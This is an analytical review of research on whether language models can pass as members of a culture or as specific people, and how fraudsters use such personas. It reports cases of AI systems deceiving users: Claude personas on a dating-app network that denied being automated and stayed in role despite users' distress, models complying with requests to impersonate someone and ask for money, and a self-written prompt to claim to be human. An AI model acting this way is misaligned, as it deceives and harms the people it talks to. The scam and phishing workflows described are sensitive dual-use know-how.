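*AgentPersonaBench* measures whether a model acts consistently with an assigned profile. The profile describes an invented person in hundreds of details, which might include that she is vegan. The model then gets an everyday errand, such as ordering dinner, that never mentions veganism. It passes if everything it orders is plant-based.

Each errand can appear as a questionnaire, a chat, a website or a desktop program. In the chat version of the dinner task, a scripted assistant repeatedly tempts the persona with animal products, with suggestions such as "just one salmon night". A language model judges the chats, but about four-fifths of all the benchmark's checks use simple rules, such as testing whether the shopping basket contains meat.

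The 20 models tested include several from late 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. Many of the other models did worse in conversation. On food tasks, the median pass rate fell from 81% in questionnaires to 49% in chats. GPT-6 Astra passed all four versions of the same errand in 64% of 140 matched cases, so a model that maintains a persona in a questionnaire may still fail to maintain it elsewhere.

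This skill doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. A vegan can come from any country, and nobody in the benchmark tries to tell whether this one is real. Another task gives the model one software developer's habits, such as writing code without comments and indenting by two spaces, which don't make someone sound like developers in general.

Consistency probably matters more as a deception gets longer. Someone using a fake identity might arouse suspicion by claiming to be vegan in March and praising a steak restaurant in June, while a two-line email about an invoice leaves little room for contradiction. The benchmark therefore measures a skill that could help someone sustain a long deception, but the skill isn't specifically cultural.

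### What a persona prompt can't add

If persona prompts gave models cultural knowledge, anyone could make a model a more convincing impostor by writing a better prompt. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar idea with 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. The questions were written with community sources and native speakers, and one asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Eight models answered the multiple-choice versions, first with no persona and then with ten personas, including a professor and a teenage boy from each of two Igbo states.

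The personas brought no consistent gain. They raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by 10.4 percentage points on average, and that of GPT-4o mini by 1.6. They lowered the accuracy of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African languages, by five or six points. No persona made a statistically significant difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The professor persona helped Llama 3.1 8B the most, but every other persona also raised its accuracy by at least eight points. Uzor and colleagues think the personas just pushed the model to answer more carefully. That seems right, since a teenage boy and a professor wouldn't bring the same knowledge.

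This suggests that the cultural knowledge comes from training, and that a persona prompt mainly affects which parts of it the model uses. The CulturalPersonas results fit this explanation. The full prompt named a country and gave two facts about it. When Dey and colleagues removed the country and its customs from the prompt, the models' scores for Brazil moved 31% further from those of real Brazilians. A question about Igbo kola nuts already names the culture, so a persona adds little useful information.

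The Igbo test had the same correct answers for both states, so it couldn't measure whether a model knew the difference between them. Some models also had almost no room to improve in English, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 99%. The study used personas only on multiple-choice questions, so a persona might still have changed how Igbo a model's writing sounded.

The models' written answers, which they gave without personas, could sound right but still be wrong. On a subset of 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97% and 26%. Several models wrote fluent, correct Igbo but got the culture wrong. Only one native speaker marked these answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are very large.

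A prompt such as "reply as an Igbo trader" therefore can't give an impostor cultural knowledge that the model never learned. The impostor could add facts about Igbo customs to the prompt, much as CulturalPersonas does for its six countries. But someone who has to find those facts first could also use them without the model, which reduces the uplift. An impostor who doesn't know the culture may not notice that facts are missing, though an Igbo reader might.

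### Scoring choices that reward passing

Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other models' written answers. Its marks agreed closely with the human marker's on language quality, but hardly at all on whether the cultural content was correct. A test judged by a model may therefore reward sounding like a member of a culture more than knowing about it.

A benchmark's criteria can push it further in this direction. According to Huang and colleagues, existing role-play tests focus on keeping up a character's tone, remembering the character's biography and never breaking role. These criteria are harmless when the character is a wizard in a game, but when the character is a Kenyan accountant, they reward much of what an impostor needs.

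Slang is the most obvious case. The father planning the tea ceremony needs an assistant that understands his slang, and he may enjoy getting some back, but that won't improve his agreement with the hotel. People also use slang to tell who belongs to their group, so a benchmark that rewards producing it partly measures the ability to pass as a member. Testing comprehension instead would keep most of the practical benefit.

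Rewarding vivid, consistent first-person life histories goes further, because it rewards the model for fabricating an identity. A model answering as a Kenyan accountant has no school days to remember, so if asked about them, it can only invent some or admit that it has none. Some honest uses need an invented history, such as a simulated patient with whom nurses practise taking a medical history. Testers could remove the reward for invention by writing the history in advance and scoring only whether the model remembers it, but someone intending to deceive could also give the model a prewritten history.

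The worst scoring choice is probably to deduct points whenever a model breaks role, because a model would then lose points for saying it's an AI when a person sincerely asks whether they're talking to a human. A benchmark can reward consistency without this rule. For example, it can penalise a vegan persona for accepting salmon and still let the model answer that question honestly.

The question that judges answer also affects what a benchmark rewards. Asking Malaysian readers whether an assistant's advice would work at a Malaysian hotel measures how helpful the advice is, while asking them whether a Malaysian wrote it measures how well the assistant passes as Malaysian.

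## Can a model pass as a member of a culture, or as a particular person?

For about twenty years, sociologists have run experiments in which judges try to tell members of a group from people pretending to belong. The pretenders were all human at first, but researchers have since tested language models in the same role, with mixed results. A recent model did well among Finns, while older ones usually failed to pass as locals in an American county.

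### Learning the talk without the craft

The experiments grew out of the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In his first version, a judge exchanges written messages with a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, and has to decide which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans went back to using human pretenders to find out whether people can learn to talk like members of a group without doing what the group does.

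Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that people can pass in conversation as members of a community they don't belong to, and call this ability interactional expertise. Collins acquired it by immersing himself in the community of gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade he could argue with them about the noise in their detectors, although he wasn't a physicist.

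The idea depends on separating the practice of a craft from an understanding of it. Nobody learns to climb by talking about climbing, but someone who spends enough time among climbers might learn to discuss it as they do. Collins and Evans suggest that a person who has learned only the talk could do as well as a full practitioner in a test involving only language. They doubted this when they began testing it in 2007 with blind people, who live surrounded by the talk of people who can see. They were looking for a limit to this fluency and were surprised not to find one.

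They acknowledge that the claim is hard to prove or disprove. A person who fails the test may not have heard enough of the talk, and a person who passes may have learned some of it by doing.

A language model is an extreme case of learning to talk about a practice without taking part in it, because it has learned from language alone, and mostly from writing. Collins argued in the 1990s that computers couldn't be intelligent because they can't join a community and be brought up in it. But if someone can learn to talk like a practitioner without doing the work, the lack of a body shouldn't stop a model from sounding like a climber or a nurse. Collins and Evans also suspect that a person's talk becomes outdated without regular contact with people who do the work. That could be a particular problem for models, whose training data ends at a fixed date.

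### Thirty-six games in Finnish

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested whether OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 could pass as a Finn (*Cultural Competence in Context*). They expected it to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

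Each judge typed any question they liked, which went to another participant and to the model. The judge then saw both answers side by side and chose the one that seemed human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and 36 people finished.

Researchers score these games with the identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

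The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and about 0 if they are guessing. Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided when the judge gave it the lowest of four confidence ratings. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. That isn't significantly different from zero, so the model passed under their preregistered rule.

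But 36 verdicts can't show that Finns are unable to tell the difference. If we give each judge a score of 1, 0 or −1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.97, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97/√36 = 0.03 ± 0.33,

or about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, roughly 23 judges would have been right and 10 wrong, which is a respectable rate of detection. At the bottom, the judges would have mistaken the model for the human twice as often as they caught it. The rule for passing is also lenient in a study this small. If 22 judges had been right and 11 wrong, the model would still have passed.

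The evidence is somewhat better for single answers. Judges made 178 choices after individual questions, with an average ratio of −0.03 and an interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. So Finns probably couldn't spot the model very reliably from one short reply, if they could at all. Judging one reply is also closer to the situation of someone who receives a single email.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the ratio. In the 58 rounds where they relied mainly on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, their ratio was −0.35, clearly worse than chance. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in a total of 23 rounds. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what the respondents would tell their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in loose spoken Finnish with a comma missing, was not to worry so much about what others think.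 The other, in tidier Finnish, was to take up exercise sooner and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the casual answer as the human one because of its style, but in most rounds like this the model had written the colloquial answer.

Language had been the most reliable way to catch human pretenders. That method failed with the model because the judges thought a machine couldn't write the way Finns talk. They did slightly better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (0.14), and better still when they looked for known weaknesses of AI (0.29), although the 0.29 result narrowly missed statistical significance. The model therefore succeeded partly because of an outdated belief, and it might do worse against judges who no longer hold it.

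The judges also had to decide which respondent was human, rather than which was Finnish. An answer that sounded foreign would have been a good reason to choose the other respondent, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model can pass as a member of a culture.

### Where models did worse

Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, asked judges whether their chat partner was a local. They recruited 230 people from one county in the upper Midwest of the United States and told each chat partner to play a convincing local. Only some of the human partners considered themselves local. Sixty judges talked to a language model (Llama 2 70B, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or early 2024). The table shows how often judges decided their partner was a local.

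| Chat partner | Local judges | Nonlocal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Local person | 22 of 27 | 15 of 17 |
| Nonlocal person playing a local | 10 of 18 | 20 of 23 |
| Language model playing a local | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Judges took the models for locals in 25 of 60 chats. Local judges believed the models about as often as they believed human outsiders. Nonlocal judges believed humans in 20 of 23 chats and models in only 11 of 30. Gao and colleagues report no significant difference among the nonlocal judges, but the p-value they print is 6.168, which is impossible because a p-value can't exceed 1. A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

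The human outsiders, participants who didn't feel local, had lived in the area for more than four years on average, so they knew its shops and streets in a way a foreign fraudster wouldn't. This makes them a tough comparison for the models, and it doesn't show how a person who had never visited would have done.

Judges complained that the models described places vaguely, expressed shallow feelings about them and had no personal memories. The judges who were most often right asked about community life and little-known spots as well as landmarks. At the end, the judges also had to say whether they had been talking to a machine. They said yes in 46 of the 60 chats with models, but also in 37 of the 85 chats with people.

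A 2025 test among rock climbers, by Segersven and Arminen, produced a similar complaint. As Segersven and Henttonen describe it, the model knew the slang and facts of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The theory of interactional expertise predicts that someone who never climbs could learn to talk about these things from climbers, so the model's failure doesn't necessarily mean that it needs a body to pass. Perhaps climbers talk about them with each other at the crag more often than they write about them.

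In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) compared seven models with people in Bangladesh. They told the models to answer as, for example, a Muslim, a woman or a supporter of one of the two main parties, and put the same questions to real people who fitted the description. Topics included the war of independence, land disputes and women's place in politics. Three Bangladeshi annotators then marked each answer as full or partial. People gave full answers about 87% of the time, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large.

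The models also seemed less like real people. On a seven-point credibility scale, which includes whether the persona "seems like a real person", people averaged 6.21 and GPT-5 averaged 5.48. The models' answers were also more cheerful, with words such as "harmony" appearing more often than in people's answers and "violence" and "corruption" less often. This might sound odd in a discussion of Bangladeshi politics.

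None of this shows that the personas would have failed to pass, because nobody had to guess who wrote an answer. Real people gave incomplete answers about 13% of the time, and an incomplete answer to a question about a coup in 1975 wouldn't mark anyone as a foreigner.

### Model, judge or place?

The Finnish result could differ from the others because the model was newer, the judges were easier to fool, Finnish culture is easier to imitate, or the prompt was better. No study varied these factors one at a time, so we can only roughly compare the results.

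The age of the model probably matters. In Bangladesh, where the questions and markers stayed the same, GPT-4o scored 49.4%, GPT-4.1 scored 56.9% and GPT-5 scored 61.7%. The models in the localness game are older than all three. But age can't explain everything, since GPT-5 was still well behind real Bangladeshis and came out only nine months before the Finnish test.

The place may matter just as much, because it determines what a judge can fairly expect the other person to know. A resident of a county can ask where to get the best bread, and a real local should have an opinion. A Finn chatting with a stranger from anywhere in Finland can ask few questions like that. The Finnish model could play a young adult from an unspecified part of the country, and no judge could have exposed it by asking about its street. A national persona is therefore probably easier to fake than a local or professional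 one, even though cultural benchmarks mostly test national ones.

The judges clearly mattered in Finland, where they relied on slang. But the judges in the American county weren't especially skilled either, since they mistook nearly half of the human partners for machines. They may have had better questions to ask.

### What a persona prompt added

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give the clearest evidence on the effect of prompts, because they tested the same models with and without a persona. Each judge texted with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes chose which was human. The participants, 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 online workers, took turns judging and being judged.

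Both prompts told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges chose the model over the real person.

| Model and prompt | Students | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
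| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised Llama's by 18 points. GPT-4.5's identification ratio was 0.28 without the persona and −0.46 with it. Since 0.28 falls inside the confidence interval for the Finnish test, the Finnish data are consistent with ChatGPT 5.2 being as easy to catch as GPT-4.5 without the persona, which judges identified nearly two-thirds of the time.

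Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that worked best. The gain is therefore what someone might get after some trial and error, and an average persona would probably add less. GPT-4o fooled people 77% of the time in the study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, but won only 21% of its games in this one, where it had no persona and the judges could compare it with a real person. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

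The persona seems to have worked by hiding evidence from judges, since a character who writes short messages and doesn't know much gives them less to go on. Judges most often explained their verdicts by how someone wrote or how the conversation flowed, and rarely by knowledge or reasoning. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they noticed that a respondent didn't know something any AI would know. A persona prompt can make a model seem more human without adding to its knowledge of the group it imitates. In the test on Igbo culture by Uzor and colleagues, personas brought no consistent gain in cultural knowledge.

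Writing such a prompt takes little skill. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to write its own prompt. The result included instructions to be brief, hesitate sometimes, avoid lists and balanced arguments, and claim to be human if asked. They also made each answer about as long as the real person's, which a fraudster couldn't do. But the target of a fraud rarely has a genuine reply to compare with the false one.

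All six systems, including ELIZA, fooled the students less often than they fooled the online workers. The students shared a campus and courses with the people they were judging, which may have helped them recognise a real fellow student. They may also have been more careful judges.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

People know far more about their friends than about other members of their culture. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances as judges. In each three-minute chat, a judge talked to either the real person or a model, and then decided which it was.

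Some models received only a prompt with a sample of the person's messages. Others were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the person's real replies. All the models in the table could also look up memories drawn from old conversations.

| Version | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 5% |
| o1, prompt only | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
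| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

A small open model fine-tuned on 500 examples for less than five dollars matched the best prompted model, but it still failed three times out of four. The 44% result is more worrying, but it required the person's whole message history, which in some cases went back 11 years, and few impostors have access to that. The judges also rejected the real person 29% of the time, so 71% is a better benchmark for success than 100%.

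The prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones got the tone right more often but changed the subject abruptly. Judges did better if they texted the person often or had more experience of AI. Being close to the person wasn't enough, since even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. Judges could reliably catch a model by asking where the person was or what had just happened in the news, but not by asking outright whether it was an AI. Shi and colleagues also found that every model they tested eventually complied with a request to pose as the person and ask for money.

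### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a machine imitates people better than their friends could, which *IMPersona* doesn't show. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two players who both claim to be someone the judge knows, and decides which one is genuine.

The researchers began with ten groups of three friends and no AI. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is close to guessing. The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that Google has since retired. They didn't train the model but gave it a personality test, notes on his writing style, a short autobiography and access to an archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms.

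In ten rounds, the AI and one of the author's friends both pretended to be him, and another friend judged. The judge chose the AI seven times (confidence interval 40% to 89%, p = 0.34). In another 20 rounds, the AI competed against the author, and the judges chose the author 13 times (confidence interval 43% to 82%, p = 0.26). Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The AI may impersonate the author better than a close friend does, and the author may be more convincing than the AI, but the study is too small to establish either.

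The rules also made judging harder. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers discouraged personal questions that would have given the answer away immediately. If friends can barely identify each other under these rules, their failure to identify a machine is weak evidence that it can pass as a particular person. The author was also playing two games at the same time, which probably made him harder to recognise.

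The judges noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. When someone called it incompetent, it didn't push back as he would have. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two of them had been for a bachelor party. The AI received the same exchange but didn't respond to it. Even so, when the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected an AI.

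### Friends and strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) provides the one direct comparison of acquaintances and strangers as judges. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The volunteer and the imitations answered the same 60 questions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

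The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation, but the strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real answers by a wide margin. This is probably because strangers can only judge whether an answer sounds like something a person with that background would say. Real people often say things that don't fit their profile, while a model tends to give the likelier answer. The flattening that spoils simulated surveys might therefore help an impostor fool strangers.

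Guo and colleagues report very small p-values, but they calculated them as if the rankings were independent, when the same few people made all the rankings. With one volunteer and 12 judges, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is plausible and fits the *IMPersona* result that people who often text someone are harder to fool.

### What personal data adds

An impostor needs the particular person's messages to reproduce most of what the friends in these studies relied on, because skill at simulating a typical member of a culture can't supply it.

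Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on those messages mainly captured the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while letting the model look up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. Adding older messages improved scores on automatic measures of similarity until the archive covered about eight years, and then stopped helping.

Style seems to be the easiest part of a persona to copy. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark for "persona skills", files of instructions that a model writes after reading someone's conversations. Another AI agent can load the file and act as that person. The researchers invented 50 people, generated 7,500 messages for them, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.4's files captured 88% to 92% of the details about how a person communicated,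 but at most 19% of demographic details such as age and birthplace.

To see whether the files changed what an agent wrote, Xiang and colleagues counted how many of a person's characteristic expressions turned up in its text. They scored the result as

gain = (r_file − r_none) / (r_full − r_none),

where r is the share of expressions that appeared when the agent had the file, no information about the person, or the person's full profile. A gain of 0% means the file made no difference, and 100% means it worked as well as the full profile. With one way of writing the files, GPT-5.4's gain was 88% for expressions tied to communication style and 37% or less for those tied to background, personality or demographics. The order changed with another method, so the result isn't universal. Rewriting people's messages in a neutral style before the model read them cut the gain for communication style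 from 87% to 6% in one test, but left most of the information about personality in place.

No human judges took part, and a language model had invented the people, so their habits may have been unusually easy for another model to pick up. The benchmark measures some of the skills needed for impersonation, but a high score doesn't mean that a model could fool someone's friends. The Personal Imitation Game suggests that it might not, since several judges caught the AI because it copied the author's style too heavily.

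Personal data is becoming easier to obtain, and the people it belongs to don't always have a say. The archive in the Personal Imitation Game included conversations with 2,949 other people. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple messages without notifying the other people in the conversations.

An impostor with cultural skill and a full archive of someone's messages still won't know what happened at this morning's meeting unless it also has access to current information. A colleague can test for this by asking about the meeting, which is probably why questions about the present worked so well in *IMPersona*.

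All of this protects people who know the person being copied. The payments clerk in Frankfurt may never have been in contact with the head of accounts in Nairobi. If the clerk knows only her name and job title, which is much like the profile that Guo and colleagues gave their strangers, an email only has to sound like something a Kenyan head of accounts would write. Similarly, someone who cloned an activist's account would mostly be writing to followers who had never met her. Cultural and professional simulation is therefore more relevant to impersonation than it first seems, because many of the people an impostor writes to don't know the person being impersonated.

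## How have fraudsters used cultural and professional personas?

Criminals already use language models to pose as romantic partners and software engineers, sometimes on a large scale. In the best-documented cases, though, the models mostly supplied fluent language, cheap labour or working code, and cultural knowledge mattered less.

### Where fluency matters in a fraud

We can split most frauds into five parts. The table applies them to the email from a supposed colleague in Nairobi.

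| Part of the fraud | What the fraudster needs | Does cultural or professional fluency help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | A firm that deals with Kenya, and the name of someone in payments | Very little |
| First contact | A believable email about an overdue invoice | Yes, though a short email needs little of it |
| Building trust | Believable replies to the clerk's questions | Yes, and more so the longer it lasts |
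| Surviving checks | An answer to "can we have a quick video call?" | Partly, but the fraudster also needs a face, a voice and current information |
| Taking payment | A bank account that the firm will pay into | Hardly at all |

The stages of a romance-baiting scam take very different amounts of work. In these scams, fraudsters court or befriend people by text for weeks and then talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews from 2022 to 2025 with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust. Senior staff handled the fake investment, money laundering and technical systems.

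So the parts of a scam where fluency helps also take the most labour. A gang might want a language model because it plays the role better than a worker, or just because it's cheaper. Cultural benchmarks could at best measure the first advantage.

Scammers can also choose personas that require little knowledge. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask for details and the woman would seem too well off to be after their money. A scammer who poses as a Kenyan accountant has less choice, because the profession has to fit the invoice.

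### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people.

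The studio made money by keeping people talking, because matching and messaging used up a quota that users bought coins to refill. It instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. Its software also invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

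Claude couldn't appear on a live video call or follow someone back on social media, so the studio recruited gig workers and mixed their profiles in with the fake ones. It paid them for each message, call and follow. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

Each exchange, viewed on its own, looked like ordinary role-play. The instructions resembled those of a companion app, and nothing in the conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in persona in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still stayed in persona.

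The studio would have needed about 350 people to match Claude's output, if each worked eight hours every day and sent one message a minute (480 a day).

There is much less evidence about culture. A studio in China writing to Americans probably benefited from a model that knows how Americans flirt. But Anthropic doesn't report how many users grew suspicious or how much they spent, so we can't tell whether more convincing American personas would have earned the studio more.

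Anthropic also warns that it chose the cases in the report because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical. The report gives no rates, so it can't show how common such frauds are, and it covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected. All but one of the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos ones, and the exception was a different kind of misuse.

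### North Korean workers in foreign technology firms

A fraudster posing as an employee has to do some work as well as chat with colleagues. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. According to the FBI, such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

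This is the clearest case of criminals using a model to cope with workplace culture. The workers used Claude to write professional emails and messages, explain technical work to colleagues, and understand workplace norms. They also used it to hide their weak English and look up cultural references that would make their personas seem authentic.

Anthropic illustrates this with simulated prompts. In two of them, a worker asks what "^_^" means and pastes in a message about the "first picnic of the season" to have it explained. In others, the worker asks how to reply to a client, which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from, and whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science, which a real software engineer from Manchester wouldn't need to ask.

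The workers used Claude mainly for programming rather than conversation. Programming made up 90% of their activity in Anthropic's breakdown. Building the visible parts of websites and apps accounted for 61% of all activity, general programming for 26% and server-side programming for 3%. The other 10% was preparing for interviews. Emails and small talk don't have their own category, so some may be counted in the others.

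The workers needed a model that could do the job, so tests of professional work, such as the one by Hu and colleagues, are probably more relevant to this fraud than tests of cultural personas.

Anthropic's conclusion that these workers couldn't write code or communicate professionally without Claude seems too strong, because the company sees what people ask Claude for, not what they could do alone. Its data also wouldn't include North Koreans who managed without Claude. Still, North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities. If a model lets people with much less training hold the same jobs, the uplift is large, though nobody has measured it.

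### Romance scams

The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied used language models daily. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their work. They used it to translate messages, draft replies from the chat history, and rewrite rough drafts in a style such as "upper-class professional". Some groups were testing automated greetings, but no insider described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself.

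Some operators also market this kind of help to scammers. Anthropic describes a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and supported romance scams in the United States, Japan and Korea. Its operators, who mostly wrote in Chinese, advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning emotionally intelligent. That suggests that scammers value fluent, warm writing in a foreign language, but the number of users doesn't measure how many victims they deceived.

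Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and asked each to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. The program added typing errors and delays, and its persona was either a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. The human partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan, which the researchers drew from real scammers' manuals.

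The 22 people who finished trusted the model significantly more than the person (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the person's.

Those percentages represent 10 people and 4 people. Since everyone had both partners, the right comparison is between those who installed only the model's app and those who installed only the person's. On an exact test, the difference is statistically significant only if all four who installed the person's app also installed the model's. The apps also differed in type, with the person recommending a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool.

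The human partners were also weaker than real scammers. They were university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their regular duties, while scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The result is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could hold someone's attention for a week, but weaker evidence that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

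Some participants briefly suspected an AI because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all accepted the partner's explanations. When the model failed to recall a name, it apologised for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, but it's also much easier to spot a machine when you know there is one and can compare it with a person.

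None of this measured whether the personas seemed Indian. One participant praised the model for being a good listener, and another came to believe they were talking to a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents' cooking. Attention and warmth may matter more than cultural detail in this kind of fraud, at least when the target has no reason to check where the other person is from.

### AI-written phishing

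Phishing emails are meant to get someone to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing emails are tailored to their recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for generic control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails with some human help.

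If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a 54% click rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The tie between the experts and the AI is therefore very approximate, but both clearly outperformed the control group. The preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, came out in December 2024, so the experiment is older than its publication date suggests.

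A much larger experiment had a less favorable result for the models. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a short profile, chose a suitable sender, such as someone inviting the recipient to a conference, and wrote the email in that sender's name. The whole system ran on openly available models such as Llama and Gemma.

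| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a researcher | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by a model | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalised AI emails got about 10% of staff with public information online to click, compared with about 7% for a generic AI email. That is roughly one and a half times the rate, but the ratio is uncertain because only about 300 of these staff received the generic email. Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, which overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who clicked less often.

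This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing professional personas. The researcher and the models had the same information and the same invented senders, yet the researcher's emails got more than twice as many clicks. The researcher was an expert in phishing and probably knew how academics write to one another. So better writing helped, which gives some support to the view that fraudsters are limited by their fluency. But the generic emails used different pretexts, including a password reset, so the study can't separate the effect of a believable colleague from that of personal details.

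Volume matters too. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, nearly 12 hours in total, and got 24 clicks. The models' emails cost about three cents each and got 330 clicks. At that price, a fraudster may not need a better persona, even if nine out of ten emails fail.

The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated AI-written emails as more realistic than real phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77), but that study did not test whether the emails would reach an inbox either.

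### Did fraud grow in Japanese?

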